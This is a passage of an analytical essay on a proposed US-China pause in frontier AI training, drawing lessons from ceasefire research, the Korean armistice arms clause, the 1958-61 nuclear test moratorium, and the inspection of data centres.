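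The researchers also doubt Anthropic's motives. The company had filed for a stock market listing three days before it published the proposal, and had said only vaguely that it was willing to slow down itself. A pause would raise barriers to newcomers and extend its advantage over competitors. The researchers conclude that without enforcement by states, corporate calls for a pause may become tools of geopolitical competition. The argument about motives is the weaker one, since a company can profit from a true warning. Verification is a serious problem whoever raises it, and according to Fudan University, Anthropic itself had acknowledged that AI would be harder to verify than nuclear weapons.

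Washington soon gave Chinese observers another reason for suspicion. On 12 June the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to block all non-Americans, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using its two newest models. Anthropic withdrew the models from all customers. The Fudan researchers suggested, with some irony, that the administration had read the pause proposal closely. Chinese observers could easily conclude that Washington uses safety measures to secure a national advantage.

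Keeping China in second place could also endanger the United States. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead might convince China that it was running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report that considered the possibility that Beijing would move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work before the advantage became permanent.

### Two fears about one agreement

The Americans who oppose a pause fear that China would close the gap, while the Chinese critics fear that the gap would become permanent or grow. One agreement cannot have both effects on the same measure. The table gives the likely result of four versions of a pause, inferred from the arguments above. It assumes that both countries comply, that China is behind in both models and chips, and that open sales would let China buy chips quickly.

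| Terms | Gap in models | Gap in chips |
|---|---|---|
| Same capability ceiling for both, chip sales open | Closes | Narrows |
| Same capability ceiling for both, chip controls kept | Closes, perhaps slowly | Widens |
| Each country held at its own level, chip sales open | Stays | Narrows |
| Each country held at its own level, chip controls kept | Stays | Widens |

Only the American fear is justified under a shared ceiling with open chip sales, and only the Chinese fear if each country is held at its own level and the chip controls stay. Under the two mixed versions, each government can cite the measure that supports its complaint, and both can be right about different things. Cheating could shift any of these results in favour of whichever side cheated more effectively.

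Either fear is enough to prevent a deal, because both governments have to sign. With the payoffs from the earlier game, suppose a government gets 3 from a pause that works, 1 from a pause that leaves it the loser, and 2 from continuing the race. It should sign only if it thinks the chance of losing out is below one half. Now suppose Washington sees a 60 percent chance that China would use the pause to catch up, and Beijing sees a 60 percent chance that the pause would lock in the American lead. If they measure the gap the same way, these chances cannot add up to more than 100 percent, so at least one government is too pessimistic, but both would still refuse. Even if they agreed that the chances were, say, 70 and 30 percent, the government facing the 70 percent chance of losing out would refuse.

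It is hard to reassure one side without alarming the other. If Washington relaxed its chip controls to reassure Beijing, it would strengthen the American case that China was using the pause to catch up. Keeping the controls, as recommended by Amodei, who urges coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls", would confirm what the commerce ministry already says. Negotiators could openly agree how many chips each country may add during the pause, but they would then have to bargain over the size of the American lead, which neither government has shown any wish to do.

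## Whether terms keep the peace or only willing parties sign them

Supporters of a pause can cite Fortna's finding that peace lasts longer under stronger ceasefire agreements. A sceptic can accept the finding and still doubt that strong terms would restrain China or the United States. The correlation may be misleading because of a selection effect, in which the parties who sign strong terms differ from those who don't. Enemies who have had enough of fighting may be readier to let in observers and pull back their troops, and they might have stayed at peace without those terms.

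In *Scraps of Paper?*, Fortna rejects the explanation that ceasefires with strong terms last only because willing governments sign them. If she is wrong, American and Chinese negotiators can put off drafting terms until both countries want to pause frontier AI development.

### How useless terms can look effective

Suppose 200 pairs of enemies have just stopped fighting. In 100 of them, both sides are willing to stay at peace, and 10 percent of these pairs return to war. In the other 100, at least one side is unwilling, and 60 percent return to war. The terms of the ceasefire do not affect these rates, but 80 percent of the willing pairs sign strong terms and only 20 percent of the unwilling pairs do.

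| | Strong terms | Weak terms |
|---|---|---|
| **Willing pairs** | 80 sign, 8 fail | 20 sign, 2 fail |
| **Unwilling pairs** | 20 sign, 12 fail | 80 sign, 48 fail |
| **All pairs** | 100 sign, 20 fail | 100 sign, 50 fail |

Among willing pairs, strong and weak agreements both fail 10 percent of the time, and among unwilling pairs both fail 60 percent of the time. Strong agreements fail less often overall, 20 percent of the time compared with 50 percent for weak ones, because a larger share of them are between willing pairs. A researcher who had only the totals would mistakenly think that strong terms prevent a lot of wars.

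Researchers can't observe willingness, so they control for observable factors such as how destructive the war was and the military balance. Suppose these factors let a researcher sort 80 percent of the pairs correctly into willing and unwilling, with errors unrelated to the terms. Comparing strong and weak agreements within each sorted group would only reduce the false gap from 30 percentage points to about 22. Fortna's controls therefore weaken the objection but cannot remove it.

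Selection can also work the other way. Two armies that expect to fight again may insist on observers, while neighbours with little left to fight about may not bother. If 20 percent of willing pairs and 80 percent of unwilling pairs signed strong terms, the totals would swap, with strong agreements failing 50 percent of the time and weak ones 20 percent. Terms that had no effect would then appear to make failure more likely.

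Now suppose that strong terms cut every pair's risk by 60 percent, from 10 to 4 percent for willing pairs and from 60 to 24 percent for unwilling ones. With the reversed signing rates, strong agreements would fail 20 percent of the time, the same rate as weak ones. A researcher comparing the two would find no effect, even though the strong terms had prevented 30 wars.

Charap and colleagues report Fortna's finding that continued mediation by an outsider is associated with a higher risk of another war, as in Cyprus and between Armenia and Azerbaijan. They conclude that such mediation is not an effective way to reinforce peace. But the link may arise because mediators stay longest where war is most likely to return.

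### Whether strong terms go to the easy cases

The direction of the selection bias depends on who signs strong terms. In *Peace Time*, Fortna tested whether strong ceasefires go to the easiest or the hardest cases, and found that states usually write stronger agreements where peace is hardest to keep. This pattern looks more like the reversed example, so a simple comparison of strong and weak agreements would understate what the terms achieve. The finding is a good reply to the sceptics, whose argument depends on strong terms going mostly to the easy cases.

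The pattern also makes sense. Buffer zones and inspections cost money and restrict what an army can do, so governments have little reason to accept them where they expect no trouble.

But the reply is incomplete, because researchers have to judge how difficult a case is from observable facts, such as how often the two countries have fought before. Two pairs of enemies can have equally dangerous records even though the leaders of one pair have privately decided never to fight again. If those leaders accept strict terms and the others refuse, then even among the hard cases, the parties that sign are the ones already willing to keep the peace.

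Troop withdrawals show how hard it is to separate intentions from terms. According to Charap and colleagues, peace lasted in every case in Fortna's study where a state withdrew beyond its prewar line, as China did in 1962 when it pulled back a further 20 kilometres from its line with India. Peace was unstable where states withdrew only to the prewar line. Israel, for example, left Sinai after the 1956 war and later fought Egypt again. A state that gives up ground it held before the war is probably not planning another war, so its withdrawal may be a sign of peaceful intentions as much as a cause of peace. Fortna warns that such withdrawals are often inseparable from a settlement of the underlying dispute.

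### What a government reveals by signing

Strong terms could be useful even if the sceptics were right that such terms restrain nobody. Charap and colleagues point out that goodwill alone does not solve the commitment problem, because the parties cannot observe each other's political will. Signing strict terms gives the other side some evidence of that will, as admitting observers does.

To see how much a government might learn from a rival's response to strict terms, suppose the numbers from the first example apply to single governments. The rival then starts with a 50 percent chance of being willing and a 35 percent chance of breaking the deal. If it accepts strict terms, the chance that it is willing rises to 80 percent and the chance of a breach falls to 20 percent. If it refuses, the chance that it is willing falls to 20 percent and the chance of a breach rises to 50 percent. The terms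 have changed nobody's behaviour, but they allow two willing governments to recognise each other.

Accepting strict terms is evidence that a government is willing to comply only if those terms are harder to accept for a government that plans to cheat. If China believed that American inspectors would never find a hidden data centre, it could sign in order to look trustworthy, and the United States could do the same if it believed Chinese inspectors would never find one of its own. Once 80 percent of unwilling governments also sign, a signature no longer helps others tell which governments are willing.

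Outside pressure can also make signing a less reliable sign of willingness. In this example, an unwilling government that is forced to sign strict terms still has a 60 percent chance of breaking them.

### When another war promises better terms

Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, studied the same wars as Fortna and were less convinced that agreements keep the peace. They accept that monitoring and penalties can help, but argue that these measures will often be inadequate if one side comes to believe it could win better terms by fighting again.

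Suppose, for example, that country A holds 40 percent of a disputed territory. It expects a new war to leave it with 60 percent, but also to cause it harm it considers as bad as losing 10 percent. War is worth 50 to A and peace only 40, so A attacks. An agreement that raises the expected harm to 25 makes war worth 35, so A stays at peace. But if A's army grows until A expects to end up with 80 percent of the territory, war is worth 55 and the same agreement no longer deters it.

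In this version, Fortna and her critics can both be right. Terms increase what a party would lose by fighting, and they keep the peace as long as that loss exceeds what the party expects to gain. Werner and Yuen therefore think that getting the settlement right, and keeping it right as circumstances change, may matter more than the measures for enforcing it.

In one study, ceasefires lasted longer after wars with consistent battle outcomes. When one army has kept winning, both governments have a similar idea of what another war would bring, so neither has much reason to fight again. After a war of mixed results, each can believe it would do better next time.

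They also found that "unnatural" ceasefires, which result from third-party pressure, were significantly more likely to fail. Such a ceasefire may not match what the two sides expected to gain by fighting on, and as Charap and colleagues explain, the pressure usually wanes. Outsiders tend to do better when they help keep a peace the enemies chose themselves. Selection may also explain part of the higher failure rate. If outside powers press hardest to stop the most dangerous wars, ceasefires in those wars would fail often even if the pressure did no harm.

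The finding about outside pressure applies unevenly to an AI pause. No third country is strong enough to force both the United States and China to stop. But under the MIRI draft, they would impose sanctions on countries that refused to join. Those countries might comply only as long as the pressure lasted, so a pause could hold between the United States and China but fail elsewhere.

The argument about changing expectations applies directly to the two leading countries. In the earlier game, the payoff from undetected cheating was 4, and catching 60 percent of cheating was enough to deter it. That detection rate would no longer be enough if the payoff rose above 4.5. New chips or a promising research idea could raise it that far during a pause, even if the agreement stayed the same.

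Werner and Yuen's argument therefore supports terms that both governments can revise. The MIRI draft has a small council to make revisions, and Plan A has a ceiling that rises by agreement. But the two countries could quarrel again over who was ahead at each revision.

### Studies that found no overall effect

Two other studies are harder to reconcile with Fortna's result. One is Werner's earlier paper, *The Precarious Nature of Peace* (1999), which studied pairs of states that had fought each other between 1816 and 1992. According to Charap and colleagues, it found that formal agreements had no effect on whether such states got into another militarized dispute, a category that includes threats and shows of force as well as wars.

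Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter (2008), in *Ensuring Peace*, expanded Fortna's dataset from 48 cases to 188 by covering 1914 to 2001. They found that the overall strength of a ceasefire agreement had almost no effect on how long peace lasted. The four studies differ in what they count.

| Study | Cases | What ends the peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortna | 48 ceasefires in wars that ended in 1946–1997 | Another war | Peace lasts longer under stronger agreements |
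| Werner (1999) | Former enemies, 1816–1992 | Any militarized dispute | Formal agreements have no effect |
| Werner and Yuen | Fortna's cases | Another war | Enforcement terms can help but are often inadequate |
| Lo and colleagues | 188 ceasefires, 1914–2001 | Another war | Overall strength has almost no effect |

Werner's definition alone could explain why she and Fortna disagree. Suppose 70 of 100 pairs with a formal agreement later clash in some way, and so do 70 of 100 pairs without one. Of those clashes, 10 grow into wars among the pairs with an agreement and 30 among the pairs without one. Werner's measure would show no difference, while Fortna's would show two thirds fewer wars among pairs with an agreement. Hotlines and joint commissions might well keep clashes from growing into wars.

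The right measure for an AI pause is less obvious. If a company exceeded a training limit by 5 percent and then stopped, the breach would be like a border skirmish, and the pause could continue after it. But a successful secret training run would also leave the agreement formally in force, and it could do the harm the governments signed the pause to prevent. A pause could therefore last for years by Fortna's measure after it had failed at its purpose, which makes Werner's negative result more worrying for AI than for war.

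The definition does not explain the result of Lo and colleagues, who also studied how long peace lasted after wars. They had nearly four times as many cases, so their margin of error should be about half of Fortna's if each added case is as informative as hers, but it may not be. Their period includes both world wars, and if researchers count each pair of enemies separately, a war between two coalitions adds many cases that all ended through the same events. The strength of an agreement may also have meant something different before 1945, when there was no United Nations to send peacekeepers. These are reasons to doubt that the larger study overturns Fortna's, but it covers many more wars and should still make anyone who relies on her result less confident.

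Lo and colleagues' main finding was that peace lasts longer when the winner replaces the loser's government. The effect faded over time if the winner installed a puppet but not if it installed a democracy. Nobody can replace a nuclear power's government to secure an AI pause, but the finding fits the sceptics' view that governments' aims matter more than the agreements they have signed.

### The exception for inspections

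According to Charap and colleagues, Lo and colleagues found that on-site verification and aerial surveillance had a statistically significant effect in prolonging peace, even though an agreement's overall strength did not.

Both results can be true, because a measure of overall strength adds useful and useless terms together. Suppose one agreement has eight provisions that do nothing, and another has two, both providing for inspections that work. The first scores as stronger, but the second lasts longer. With enough cases like these, someone who looked only at the total scores would miss the value of inspections.

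The result could also be luck. Someone who tests ten useless provisions separately, at the usual 5 percent threshold, has about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one that seems to work. Luck is a less likely explanation here because the political scientist Michaela Mattes, like Charap and colleagues, found that provisions for military inspections were effective. She studied 125 territorial disputes between states from 1919 to 1995. Those disputes probably include some of the same enemies, so the two results are not fully independent.

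Only about a quarter of Fortna's 48 ceasefires, or roughly 12, included confidence-building measures, the category that covers inspections. She concluded that this was too few to judge their effect. If 3 of those 12 had failed and 12 of the other 36 had too, the failure rates would be 25 and 33 percent, and one more failure among the 12 would make them equal. Agreements also tend to combine several terms, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one. If 10 of the 12 agreements with inspections also had a joint commission, only two would be left for measuring the effect of inspections alone.

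Here too, the parties that accept inspections may be those already willing to keep the peace. Even so, inspections have the best support of any term in these studies, because some of the evidence for them comes from researchers who found no benefit in strong agreements as a whole. Negotiators with little time should secure inspections before other terms.

### From past wars to one agreement

All these studies estimate averages, mostly across wars between countries much weaker than the United States and China. Great powers rarely fight each other, and some of the terms studied are less common when they do. Charap and colleagues note that peacekeeping missions are rarer in conflicts between large, powerful states. Fortna expected the same in conflicts involving a permanent member of the UN Security Council, such as the United States or China, because permanent members can veto a mission.

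The nearest precedent is the Korean armistice of 1953, which American and Chinese commanders both signed. It had strong terms and it has held, but many other things could explain the long peace in Korea, so this one case cannot show what the terms contributed.

Averages can still roughly guide a decision. Suppose an official thinks that a pause with weak terms has a 50 percent chance of failing within two years. If strong terms halve the risk, as an optimistic reader of Fortna might assume, the chance of failure falls to 25 percent. If strong terms do nothing, as the main result of Lo and colleagues suggests, it stays at 50 percent. An official who finds both possibilities equally believable should put the risk under strong terms at 37.5 percent. That improvement is large enough to justify considerable inconvenience, but the starting figure of 50 percent is a guess, and studies of ceasefires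 can't supply the real one.

Charap and colleagues take a similarly practical view of Ukraine. They advise negotiators to include the provisions with the best evidence behind them, without claiming that strong terms will decide whether a ceasefire there lasts. The advice is sound when the provisions have few drawbacks. Some of the terms in the AI proposals have serious drawbacks, such as inspections that could expose secrets. The evidence from ceasefires is too weak to justify these terms by itself, so the case for each must also rest on how it would work in practice.

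The record gives even less reason to hope that a well-drafted agreement could restrain a government that wants to race. Trump's refusal in September to slow American AI puts his government closer to the unwilling group for now. Chinese officials have not had to show whether they would accept strict terms, because nobody has offered them a pause that would bind both countries.

Such an offer would produce evidence about these two governments that no study of past wars can provide. A country that agreed to inspections on its own soil would give its rival a reason to believe it was willing to pause. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because a government might want a pause and still fear letting foreign inspectors into its most valuable data centres.

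## Two past pauses that banned arming

The ceasefires in Fortna's data are an imperfect guide to an AI pause because they usually let both armies rearm. Two Cold War agreements were more like an AI pause. The Korean armistice of 1953 banned both sides from bringing in additional weapons, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons from late 1958 to 1961. Each restriction broke down within four years, though neither breakdown led to a large war.

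### The Korean arms clause

The American-led UN Command signed the armistice with the North Korean and Chinese commanders on 27 July 1953. Paragraph 13(d) of the *Armistice Agreement for the Restoration of the South Korean State* (1953, full text at the USC US-China Institute) prohibited both sides from bringing reinforcing combat aircraft, armoured vehicles, weapons or ammunition into Korea. They could replace what they had lost or worn out, but only "piece-for-piece", with items of the same type and effectiveness. A neighbouring clause let them rotate soldiers one for one, up to 35,000 a month.

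Every replacement had to come through one of ten ports of entry, five on each side, and the importing side had to report each shipment. The armistice provided for twenty inspection teams, ten at the ports and ten in reserve to investigate suspected violations elsewhere. The inspectors were to come from four countries that had not fought in the war, two nominated by each side. The UN Command chose Sweden and Switzerland, and the northern side chose Poland and Czechoslovakia, both Soviet allies. Each pair supplied half the officers on every team.

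The inspectors could check what weapons were arriving but had no authority to examine secret designs. Inspectors in an AI pause might need a similar limit, so that they could count chips but not see a model's parameters.

*The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (Jonsson, 2006) reports that the northern authorities obstructed the inspectors from the first month. The teams had to announce inspections two hours ahead and could not see original shipping documents. At the railway station in Manpo they checked about four trains a week, and the contents always matched the North Korean figures exactly. The head of the Swedish delegation visited the border town of Sinuiju in November 1953 and saw boxes of apples at one station and scrap metal at another. Meanwhile, the North was laying railway track around the ports and bringing in trainloads of new equipment, according to Time's *The End of 13D*.

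That October, the UN Command asked inspectors to visit an airfield where it believed the North had smuggled in Soviet jets packed in containers. The Polish and Czechoslovak members delayed the visit. When the team arrived, it found no containers, and the Swiss member asked for the flight log to learn whether the jets at the base had been there since the war. The base commander refused to show it, and the four countries could not agree on a report. Inspectors monitoring an AI pause who found a powerful model on a company's servers would have the same difficulty establishing whether its training had finished before the pause began.

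Jonsson reports that inspectors faced similar restrictions in the South from April 1954, and that the UN Command had been careless with its reports on weapons shipments. Still, by its own count, the Command submitted 1,969 such reports. It counted only 162 from the North, none of which mentioned aircraft. The head of the Swedish delegation thought effective control would take at least a hundred or so inspection sites, far more than the armistice provided.

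### How the UN Command left the clause

In June 1956 the UN Command made the inspectors leave the South Korean ports. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the decision quotes the defence that this was a "remedial step" by one party to a contract after the other had failed to comply. On 21 June 1957 the Command announced that it no longer considered itself bound by paragraph 13(d) either. It said it would return to the clause once the military balance was restored and the North showed it was willing to comply. According to Time, North Korea had ended the war with no jets or working airfields for them, and by the spring of 1957 it had more than 500 jet fighters and 25 airfields.

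Washington also had its own reasons for wanting to leave. An American memo in the National Security Archive discusses two primarily atomic weapons, the Honest John rocket and a 280mm gun, that the United States could not justify bringing in under the armistice. America's allies were uneasy. In the State Department's *Record of a Meeting, Department of State, Washington, May 16, 1957* (1957), the Australian ambassador says that it is "extremely important to prove the breach". According to Jonsson, American officials found that hard to do because the inspectors had seen so little.

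*The Journal of Soviet Ambassador to the DPRK A. M. Puzanov* (1957) records North Korea's foreign minister, Nam Il, saying that the Americans had made up the violations and might now try to "legalize" their own weapons imports. If Time's figures are even roughly right, the violations were real, but Nam Il was right that Washington wanted to bring in new weapons. An AI pause could end in a similar dispute. A government that wanted to resume training would have a strong incentive to believe weak evidence of cheating by the other side, and outsiders might be unable to judge that evidence.

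The North gained most from the clause while it lasted. It built an air force in under four years, while the two American divisions in the South made do with old weapons. But the UN Command recovered quickly once it stopped complying. Time reported that F-100 jets, which could deliver atomic bombs, would begin to arrive that same week. The clause applied only to Korea, so American factories had kept making better weapons, and the Command only had to ship them in. A country that had honoured an AI pause would have no better model ready to use and would have to train one.

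The breach ended the other side's restraint toward the North, which now faced atomic-capable aircraft across the line. The United States mainly suffered damage to its reputation, because the UN Command had acted alone when the armistice required both commanders to agree to any amendment.

Large-scale war did not resume. According to a State Department cable in the National Security Archive, the UN Command planned to announce that it would continue to "fully observe" the ceasefire. Both sides came to want the neutral commission to stay, with a much smaller staff, as a sign that the armistice was still in force. Jonsson thinks its presence helped secure the peace, though the American defence treaty with South Korea probably helped too.

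The ceasefire survived because it did not depend on the arms clause. An AI pause would consist almost entirely of an equivalent clause, so little would remain if that clause failed. Negotiators could still set up a channel for reporting AI incidents under a separate agreement, so that the channel would continue if the pause ended.

### The nuclear test moratorium

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished an intensive series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. President Eisenhower was annoyed by the timing and went ahead with the tests he had planned. In August he offered to suspend testing for a year from 31 October, while the three countries negotiated a permanent ban.

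*Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023) describes how the advance notice set off a rush to test. Eisenhower had already expanded that summer's tests so that American laboratories could collect data before a possible halt, and a second series ended just before the deadline. The Soviet Union carried out 17 tests in September and October, then two more on 1 and 3 November, which Eisenhower chose to overlook. If governments announced an AI pause months ahead, developers would have the same incentive to finish as many training runs as they could before it began.

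No treaty established the moratorium, and no inspectors checked compliance. In August 1959 the United States extended its promise not to test to the end of that year, and the Soviet Union promised not to test for as long as the Western powers didn't. When the American promise ran out, Eisenhower said that the United States was free to test but would continue to abstain. The moratorium lasted another 20 months with little more than these statements to support it.

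The talks on a permanent ban stalled over inspection. According to Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, Western and Soviet scientists agreed in the summer of 1958 on a system of 170 monitoring posts, which they concluded could detect 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. But by January 1959, new American data suggested that the limit was nearer 20 kilotons, so the United States wanted more inspections on Soviet soil. In 1961 it asked for up to 20 a year and then came down to 12, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

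Burr and Montford note that the discouraging American data turned out to be wrong. They also quote the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Moscow may therefore have refused inspections to hide weakness rather than cheating. A Chinese government that refused to open its data centres might likewise be hiding how few good chips it had.

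American officials increasingly feared secret Soviet tests, but in April 1961 intelligence analysts judged such tests unlikely because exposure would hurt Moscow politically. Two scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory were not very worried either, according to *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985), a history by a physicist who helped run the American tests. One of them, Carson Mark, argued that explosions small enough to hide could not have changed the strategic balance much. An AI pause would be far easier to accept if the same were true of any training run small enough to hide.

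### The resumption of testing

The Soviet Union was preparing to test again, and the moratorium did not forbid preparation. The State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961) states that work at the Soviet test sites had been under way "for many months" and that Moscow had probably made its decision in late July. Moscow announced the decision on 30 August 1961 and exploded the first device two days later.

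The foreword to Ogle's history counts 45 Soviet explosions in 65 days. Fourteen exceeded a megaton, the equivalent of a million tons of TNT. The biggest was the largest nuclear weapon ever tested. The foreword puts its yield at 63 megatons, while NTI's *Central Test Site of Russia on Novaya Zemlya* gives 50.

The Americans had also been preparing, on a smaller scale. In June 1961 officials approved work on test tunnels in Nevada and charged it to a research programme on detecting underground explosions. Ogle quotes the head of the weapons programme warning that any disclosure might suggest the United States was not negotiating in good faith. Both governments had good reason to prepare in case the talks failed, but such preparations also look like a plan to break the agreement. A company that kept its next training run ready to start during an AI pause would raise the same suspicion.

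The United States tested underground on 15 September, two weeks after the first Soviet explosion. McDonnell cites historians who found that this series had little scientific value because the laboratories had assembled it hurriedly and without enough instruments. The United States did not resume testing in the atmosphere until the spring of 1962. President Kennedy had political reasons to hesitate, and the country had also disbanded the organisation that ran its Pacific tests and taken apart most of the site. It used a British site, Christmas Island, instead. Moore writes in *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962* that the British government was very reluctant to resume testing.

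So a country that had prepared gained a lead of more than half a year in the most important kind of testing over one that had let its capacity decline. The lead was in test data rather than finished weapons. Intelligence analysts thought it very unlikely that the new tests would produce usable weapons within the next few months. The United States therefore had time to respond, which a country would not have after a rival's successful AI training run.

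It is harder to say who gained from the moratorium as a whole. McDonnell thinks the United States stood to benefit more, because a halt would have preserved its lead, and he finds it puzzling that Moscow proposed one. After the moratorium, the arms race resumed at a faster pace. The three powers had carried out 231 atmospheric tests from 1953 to 1958, or about 39 a year. In 1961 and 1962 the two sides carried out more than 200 tests of all kinds, nearly all in the last 16 months of that period. Plan A's destruction of new chips is meant to prevent this kind of rebound.

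The announcement hurt Moscow's reputation abroad. Leaders of non-aligned countries were about to meet in Belgrade, and Time reported that even the most cautious of them sharply criticized the Soviet Union. Khrushchev, who was pressing the West over Berlin, seems to have expected this and decided that frightening people was worth it. The breach also made it harder to agree on another pause without inspections. In a letter of 7 October, listed in the State Department's *October 1961*, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission opposed returning to an "uncontrolled moratorium".

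### What the 1963 treaty left out

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 made both sides more interested in a deal, but they still could not agree on inspections, so they narrowed the ban. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 5 August 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space, which countries could detect without sending inspectors into each other's territory. It allowed underground tests.

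The treaty stopped the superpowers' atmospheric tests and most of the fallout they caused. It did much less to slow the arms race, because underground testing became routine. France and China did not sign and went on testing in the atmosphere for years. Even the narrower ban needed some tolerance of possible technical violations. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) describes a "gentlemen's agreement" that spared both superpowers public criticism over them.

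Negotiators of an AI pause could avoid the problem in the same way, by banning only the training runs that each country can reliably detect in the other. Such a ban might last, but developers would shift their effort to what remained legal, such as better algorithms and smaller runs. A ban on the largest runs could therefore satisfy both governments while doing little to slow AI development.

### Where an AI pause differs from both

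McDonnell compared the moratorium with two other attempts at nuclear cooperation between Washington and Moscow. He concluded that cooperation is more likely to last when neither side worries about relative gains, when leaders take a long view, and when cheating is hard to hide. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but an AI pause looks weak on at least the first and last of these conditions. The table compares an AI pause with the earlier agreements.

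| | Ordinary ceasefire | Korean arms clause | Test moratorium | AI pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What stops** | Firing | Bringing in extra weapons | Nuclear explosions | Training more capable models |
| **What reveals a breach** | Shelling | New aircraft at airfields | Blast, fallout or tremors | Perhaps nothing visible |
| **Who has to stop** | Armies | Armies | Government weapons programmes | Mostly private companies |
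| **Reward for continuing** | Military | Military | Military | Military and commercial |

The Soviet tests of September 1961 were impossible to miss, so Kennedy could respond within two weeks. If one side trained a model in secret, the other could not start to respond until it found out. Methods for checking AI commitments are also less developed. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) draw on past cooperation between countries to suggest verification mechanisms, but they write that these vary in maturity and need more research and testing. The dispute over underground tests is a reason to do that work before negotiations start, because new data can upset an agreement that both sides thought they could verify.

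Nuclear tests had no paying customers, yet the laboratories still lobbied. Ogle describes how the Livermore laboratory pressed throughout the moratorium for readiness to test. AI companies would also face pressure from investors and customers. But a company that still earned money from its existing models could keep its engineers and data centres, whereas the American test organisation in the Pacific fell apart. This would help the side that had kept to the pause recover from a breach, but it would also make the pause easy to abandon.

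Eisenhower could stop American nuclear tests by order because his government ran the programme. In an AI pause, the American government would have to make private companies comply, and the Chinese government could not easily tell whether a company was cheating or the American government was. A similar dispute arose during the test moratorium, which France had not joined. The Soviet negotiator had already implied that France might be testing on behalf of the Americans and the British, and after France tested a bomb in the Sahara in April 1961, he warned that further French tests could compel the Soviet Union to resume testing. The American or Chinese government could make the same complaint about an AI company in a third country.

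The difference that most favours an AI pause is that the technology could harm the country that cheats. Fallout from nuclear tests was also a shared danger, but a country could test a bomb without much fear of destroying itself. McDonnell concludes that during the moratorium each superpower saw the other as its main adversary and neither saw a common threat. People who fear losing control of advanced AI think a secret project could be a disaster for its own side too.

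In the earlier game, a party got 3 for keeping the deal and 4 for cheating undetected. If cheating also carries a chance *p* of a disaster that leaves the cheater with 0, it is worth 4(1 − *p*), which is less than 3 when *p* is above one quarter. A government that believed the risk was that high would keep the deal without inspectors, as long as it expected the other side to do so too. But a government that put the risk at 5 percent would value cheating at 3.8 and would still be tempted to cheat.

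## Monitoring declared data centres

A government tempted to cheat may hold back if it expects the other side to find out. After a war, much of this detection falls to ceasefire monitors. In an AI pause, inspectors could do the same job at declared data centres, which are those that owners have reported and opened to checks. Undeclared sites need other methods, such as tracing chips from the factory.

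### What ceasefire monitors do

When a shell lands on a village, each army tends to blame the other. Monitors can examine the crater to work out where the shell came from, then ask the commander on that side to explain. A nervous gun crew may have fired a single shell by mistake, but if the monitors also find new ammunition dumps behind the line, an attack is more likely. The other army can use these findings to decide whether to overlook the shell or prepare for an attack. Monitors also make it harder to prepare an offensive unnoticed.

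Former enemies can do some of the monitoring themselves. Michaela Mattes found inspections by the parties effective in her study of territorial disputes. Charap and colleagues recommend them for Ukraine, suggesting that Russian and Ukrainian officers on a joint commission could inspect each other's forces, much as the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe provided. The AI equivalent would be American and Chinese engineers visiting each other's data centres.

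Charap and colleagues also want outside monitors, even though both armies already watch each other with drones and satellites. Outsiders with their own cameras can judge a dispute without relying on what either army chooses to show them.

According to CSIS, outside monitors tend to reduce large-scale violence but not minor clashes. CSIS doesn't explain how it reached this finding, but the pattern is plausible. A soldier can fire a few rounds before any monitor arrives, while an offensive takes weeks of visible preparation. Inspectors in an AI pause might likewise be better at preventing one huge training run than many small ones. The small runs would be tolerable at first, but they would matter more each year as algorithms improved.

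The front line in Ukraine is about 3,300 km long, and monitoring it at the staffing ratios of past missions would take roughly 330,000 peacekeepers, or 100 per kilometre. That is more than the United Nations has deployed worldwide, so Charap and colleagues conclude that sensors would have to do much of the monitoring. Data centres are far more compact. If a country declared 500 and each needed a resident team of 20, then 10,000 inspectors would be enough.

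### When monitoring changes little

Better sensors do not always improve compliance. *Do Eyes in the Sky Ensure Peace on the Ground?* (Sticher and Verjee, 2023) examines the international mission that monitored eastern Ukraine before the 2022 invasion, the most technologically advanced ceasefire mission up to then. Drones, cameras and satellite images let the monitors see more but had little effect on whether the parties complied. The mission had no mandate to say who was responsible for a violation, so neither side had much reason to fear being caught on camera. The same technology might improve compliance more in a mission that could assign blame and trigger penalties.

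In the game between A and B, the prospect of discovery deterred A only because B would then resume its own work. If B discovers the cheating and does nothing, A gains from cheating however good the inspectors are.

Inaccurate monitoring can undermine a pause. Suppose inspectors check 1,000 sites, of which 20 are cheating. They catch 18 of the 20 but also wrongly accuse 49 of the 980 honest sites, or 5 percent. Nearly three quarters of their accusations are false. A government that resumed training after any accusation would end a pause that the other side was mostly keeping.

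Biased inspectors make errors that favour one side. If they wrongly clear a site because they favour its government, the other country keeps holding back while its rival trains models. If they accuse a site unfairly, its government has a good excuse to expel them. Balancing the team does not fully solve this, because the inspectors can deadlock, as they did in Korea.

Fast detection matters more for an AI pause than for most ceasefires. In the earlier example, 100,000 chips finished a large training run in about 17 days. Inspectors who came every three months might find evidence of such a run weeks after the developer had finished the model.

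Some parties will also commit small violations to learn what monitors notice. A company could under-report its chip use by 1 percent, then by 2 percent, and see whether anyone asks. Inspectors should therefore ask about small discrepancies early, without treating each one as a breach.

### Six ways to check a cluster

By 2025 the European Union, the United States and China had all introduced some reporting requirements for AI developers. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that such self-reporting does not replace outside checks.

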